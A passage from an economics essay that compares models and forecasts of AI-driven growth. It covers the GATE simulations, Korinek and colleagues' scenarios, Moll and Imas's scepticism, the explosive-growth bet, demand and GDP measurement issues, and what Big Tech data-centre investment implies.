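where K is ordinary capital, F is land and other things that nobody can make more of, and T combines the work that people and digital workers do on all tasks. A stays constant, so all the growth comes from the other terms. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of about 0.6 by default. An imaginary planner decides how much the world consumes and how much it invests, looking far ahead. People whose tasks AI takes over move to other tasks at once.

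In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho report that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. To exceed 30% a year, AI has to automate 50 to 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho did not believe the timing, since their default simulation has the economy growing by 23% in 2027. They therefore slowed growth in the simulation by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure how much AI could ever automate, and that displaced workers never find other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

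The planner in GATE would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. With the first two brakes on, it would still have invested about 15%. Actual investment in AI chips and data centres is only now approaching $1 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, but accept that investors may see problems that GATE leaves out. These probably include robots, which GATE does not model separately, and the years firms need to adopt a technology. Some AI researchers think GATE is too cautious, because in the model AI software can improve itself very rapidly only if the whole economy also grows at absurd rates.

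### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The model by Korinek and colleagues, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, has no such loop. The user chooses how far AI will have advanced by 2030, and the model calculates the effects on output, wages and employment. Five inputs describe AI, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
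|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain on work done with AI (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated one | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
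| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

A gain of 0.45 means that a person with AI's help gets 57% more done, or that AI does the task alone for 36% less. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected of AI, and the typical respondent's answers imply that GDP would be 8.6% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, close to the substantial scenario. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time at all, even on tasks that suit it.

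Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that economists who read a draft disagreed about which scenarios were realistic. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others felt the modest one understated what the data already showed. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

The amount of capital needed is another reason to doubt the extreme scenario. When AI automates a task, a machine has to do the work, so firms need more machines. In the extreme scenario, the US capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. The model puts the stock without AI at about 3.5 times GDP, so the increase is worth roughly $66 trillion, and firms would have three and a half years to pay for it. Chips wear out faster than buildings, so the same yearly cost corresponds to a smaller stock, but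 firms would still have to spend well over $10 trillion. If capital is harder to get than the model normally assumes, GDP is 21% higher instead of 32%, and the average wage is 9% lower than without AI.

### Why the results are so far apart

The two models treat complementary tasks in nearly the same way, with elasticities of 0.6 and 0.5. Their growth rates are also closer at the same level of automation than in their headline figures. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks and does 60% of the work in them, so it does 30% of the economy's work, and GDP grows by 15.4% a year. At that level of automation, growth in GATE is above 20%.

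Some of the remaining gap comes from how much work AI does on each task. In GATE, the number of digital workers grows as fast as the planner buys chips, while in the extreme scenario AI makes the affected work a little over twice as productive. Displaced workers in GATE also start new work immediately, whereas in the extreme scenario nearly 18% of office and professional workers are unemployed in 2030.

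The largest difference is how quickly AI gets that far. GATE's planner spends a quarter of world output on AI and uses it for each task as soon as it can do that task. Korinek and colleagues start from survey evidence that people used AI for about 1.4% of US work in mid-2026, and assume that share rises to between 4% and 30% by 2030. Their inputs do not respond to the growth AI causes. In their model, higher output funds more research, but that research does not make AI better at its tasks.

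With frozen models, GATE's loop would stop. If AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, even unlimited AI work would raise T to at most 2.5 times its starting level, or 1.7 times if displaced workers could not move. Five years of 20% annual growth would reach the higher limit. So even if a simulation shows 20% growth at 30% automation, an economy whose AI stayed at that level would not necessarily keep growing at that rate.

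### Where frozen instances would fall

To place a billion frozen instances among the scenarios, suppose they affect 40% of US work and the gain is 0.45, as in the middle of the task-by-task estimates. Suppose also that half of their use is automation and that people get one new task for every two that AI takes over. Both of these values come from the modest scenario and suit agents that still often need help. Finally, suppose firms use the instances for 40% of the affected work by 2030 and eventually for all of it.

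The table gives the results from Korinek and colleagues' equations, leaving out unemployment and faster research. The first row shows a range, from no extra capital to the model's usual supply. In the other rows, firms have had time to buy all the capital they want.

| | GDP | Average wage | Capital stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, half of AI use is automation | +4 to 8% | −4 to +4% | 0 to +10% |
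| Full use, all of it assistance | +18% | +18% | +18% |
| Full use, half of it automation | +27% | +20% | +39% |
| Full use, three quarters automation, fewer new tasks | +47% | +22% | +83% |

In 2030, the frozen instances would fall between the modest and substantial scenarios. Even at full use, the middle case stays below the extreme scenario's 2030 level.

TFP rises by about 10% in all three cases of full use, the same as in the task-by-task formula when every exposed task is profitable. GDP rises by more when AI does the work alone, because machines take over some tasks and people move to others. But the extra machines cost money, and in the last row about 33 of the 47 percentage points of GDP growth are payments to the owners of capital, who had to save more to provide it. The wage column is therefore a better guide than GDP to how much richer an ordinary worker would be.

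If full use took ten years and half of that use was automation, the instances would add about 2.4 percentage points a year to growth. With 2% growth from other sources, the economy would grow by 4.4% a year for the decade and then return to 2%. If laws reserved a third of the affected work for people, the eventual gain would be 17% instead of 27%.

### Moll and Imas against double-digit growth

Several people in the AI industry expect much faster growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has suggested that AI could push growth to 10 or 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30% and beyond, and Sholto Douglas has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

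Moll and Imas say they are "extremely bullish" about what AI will be able to do. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and regard 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion once machines replace labour. Such results, they argue, depend on five assumptions that must all hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
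2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

Frozen models fail the first and last of these requirements almost by definition. For models that keep improving, a list of five requirements can make fast growth look less likely than it is, because the requirements are not independent and not all of them are strictly necessary. If they were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be only 17%. But AI that could do every job could also do research, and growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model can exceed 30% a year without any technological progress. The argument for fast growth depends mostly on the first two requirements. For the fourth, cyber incidents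 would have to cost the US about $3 trillion in a year to take ten percentage points off its growth, unless they also frightened firms into disconnecting their AI systems.

Moll and Imas also distinguish AI from a million new workers added to the US economy. New workers would do whatever work paid best, including building and nursing, and would spend their wages, while AI instances can do only certain tasks and buy nothing for themselves. The difference might matter little at first, because the people AI replaced could move to other work. But if AI can do 40% of US work, about 65 million worker-equivalents would be enough to do all of it at its present volume, and each further million would add less than the one before.

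For the same reason, nobody can value a very large number of instances at today's wages. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) interpret one of Amodei's forecasts as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, the average for office and professional work. They note that the total, $52 trillion a year, is far beyond even their most extreme scenario. By the same method, a billion instances working around the clock would be worth $735 trillion a year, about seven times what the world produces.

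### The bet and the case for faster growth

Moll has bet $40,000 against the philosopher William MacAskill's $10,000 that explosive growth is not coming soon. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) also includes Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen on MacAskill's side, which has staked $60,000 in total, and Andrew Ho on Moll's, which has staked $240,000. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier. Comparing with the earlier peak excludes rebounds from deep recessions. The population figure counts only humans, even if official statistics later include AI systems.

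At these odds, betting on fast growth makes money on average if the chance of such a year is above 20%. Moll and Ho presumably think the chance is lower, but the bet doesn't show how much lower. It also tests a narrower claim than the essay makes. If the economy grew by 12% a year from 2030, Moll would win the bet even though his broader argument had turned out to be wrong. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, MacAskill would narrowly win around the start of 2030.

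Published arguments for faster growth mostly argue against ruling it out. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and concluded that none was decisive. Potlogea and Ho considered highly confident sceptics, who give growth above 30% less than a 1% chance of being possible this century. They found this view "very difficult to rationalize", because a fairly standard model kept producing rapid growth even after they added factors that slow it. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so all four views could be right.

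Evidence about AI may not settle this disagreement soon. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) observes that the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that the cause may be their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. Someone who starts from two centuries of growth at about 2% a year needs much stronger evidence to expect rapid growth than someone who starts from a model in which only labour limits growth. Moll and Imas attribute the insiders' forecasts to people's tendency to extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy.

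### What people would want to buy

The economist Diane Coyle objects that almost all studies of AI and growth consider only supply. She argues that few people ask what the higher productivity will be for, yet output has economic value only if it meets people's needs. Her opening remarks at a debate, which appear in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), respond directly to the Anthropic scenarios.

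Coyle gives examples of technologies that changed the world and then became a small part of the economy. In the middle of the nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity generation is now about 2% of UK GDP, and printing is 0.5%. If AI becomes as cheap, its share should shrink too, and Coyle expects value to move towards human relationships, trust and things made by hand. Imas similarly predicts in *What will be scarce?* that spending will shift to a "relational sector", in which the person who provides a service is part of what the customer pays for.

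The shrinking share directly reduces AI's contribution to measured growth, because US statisticians weight the growth of each product by its recent share of spending. If AI services are 10% of spending and their volume grows by 50% in a year, they add about 5 percentage points to GDP growth. If their price then falls by 90% relative to everything else, with an elasticity of 0.5, their share drops to about 3.4%, and another year of 50% growth adds only 1.7 points. If the price kept falling, AI output could grow by half every year while its contribution to GDP growth shrank toward zero.

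Coyle's criticism of the scenarios is only partly fair. Korinek and colleagues' elasticity of 0.5 already makes spending shift away from whatever AI makes cheap, which is one reason their results are not larger. And a small share today does not mean a technology contributed little while it was spreading. But Korinek and colleagues' model does assume that people buy everything the economy can produce.

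### Who could pay for it

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers what might happen without that assumption. If AI replaces most workers and wages collapse, firms may expect too few customers and stop investing, so output falls even though the economy could produce more. Imas starts with a parable about an island where 100 workers and 10 owners of capital live on fish and coconuts.

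Suppose everyone on such an island eats ten fish a day, and the owners then buy machines that can catch all 1,100. The workers lose their wages and can no longer buy fish. If each owner wants at most 20 fish, the island can sell only 200 a day. The owners could avoid this by hiring the workers to build houses, by paying taxes to support them, or by putting their income into more machines. But more fishing machines would be a poor investment, because the existing ones can already catch more fish than people will buy.

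The extreme scenario is much milder than this. Total pay in 2030 is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, so workers as a group could still buy as much, although office and professional workers would earn 31% less in total. The whole gain, about $11 trillion a year, goes to the owners of capital. If they saved half of it and firms did not want to invest the money, about 12% of the economy's output would lack buyers. Central banks could cut interest rates and governments could spend more, but few have ever had to fill so large a gap.

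Such a shortage is unlikely during the boom, because firms would need enormous amounts of capital and would borrow the owners' savings to pay for it. The danger would come when this investment slowed. In the cases with frozen instances at full use, average wages rise by about a fifth, so workers would have the money to buy much of the extra output. But those who were laid off would first have to find new jobs, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the possibility that layoffs reduce spending and so cause more layoffs.

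### What GDP would miss

If ten million people who used to pay an accountant $200 to do their taxes switch to a chatbot at no extra charge, they get the same service, but spending on accountants falls by $2 billion. Statisticians usually see only that accountants have fewer customers, so real GDP falls until the accountants find other work and the customers spend the money they saved on something else. If statisticians treated the chatbot as a cheaper version of the same service, they would record a fall in prices and no loss of real output.

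GDP has never counted unpaid work at home, so it doesn't include the result when a parent uses AI to plan meals, teach a child fractions or fix a boiler. It can also miss improvements in quality. If a doctor using AI made fewer wrong diagnoses in the same number of appointments at the same price, measured health-care output would stay the same.

These gaps are probably too small to hide explosive growth. The US has about 260 million adults. If each got $1,000 worth of unrecorded benefits from AI a year, the total would be $260 billion, less than 1% of GDP. To hide a single year of 10% growth, unrecorded benefits would have to rise by about $11,500 per adult that year, and by more the next year to hide a second. Some people might value a free doctor or lawyer that highly, but most would not.

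GDP can also overstate what AI contributes. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) points out that GDP counts huge spending on data centres immediately but misses some of the benefits that spread through the rest of the economy. National accounts record software and research as investment, but companies often book the cost of training a model or refining its data as an ordinary expense, so a valuable asset may never appear in the accounts. GDP also counts replacements for worn-out equipment as output. If firms own $1 trillion of chips that lose a quarter of their value each year, they have to spend $250 billion a year just to maintain the value of what they own.

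Statisticians could instead measure AI's output by the computing power it uses, but with a billion instances this would overstate growth by more than GDP understates it. Many instances would be doing work of very little value, and rewriting an email for the fifth time would count as much as finding a fault in a bridge design if both used the same number of chips. The world's AI computing power has recently grown about 2.6-fold in a year, so this measure would show AI output rising by 160% a year.

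### What the investment implies

The amount companies spend on building data centres gives some idea of how much demand they expect. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter put the total at $755 billion for 2026 and estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027. They ask how much more productive AI would have to be for this spending to make financial sense.

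If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, the $155 billion of 2022 was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. In their model, the stock that firms want is proportional to the productivity of the AI sector. A jump in productivity therefore leads to a burst of building, followed by higher spending on replacements. The firms' investment from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, which implies that productivity has become

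(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.7

times as high. At that multiple, about half of the money enlarges the stock and the other half replaces what wears out. Before the jump, the AI sector made up around 3% of US output, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5% to GDP by 2030.

Wachter and Wachter also consider further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and another in 2030. If both happened, AI would add 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030, though their introduction gives about 40 for this case. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so only the 5% is based on firms' spending.

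The firms may be wrong, as telephone companies were in the late 1990s when they laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Wachter and Wachter add that each firm may be investing as if it will win the whole market, which all five cannot do. Repeating the calculation for each firm separately gives implied jumps ranging from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle.

Their case with no further jumps is the closest to frozen models, and its 5% is within the 4 to 8% that frozen instances might add by 2030. But the firms have ordered much of their equipment to train better models, and they expect customers to pay more as the models improve. If progress stopped at the level of late 2026, the firms would probably cancel some of the data centres that a billion instances would need.
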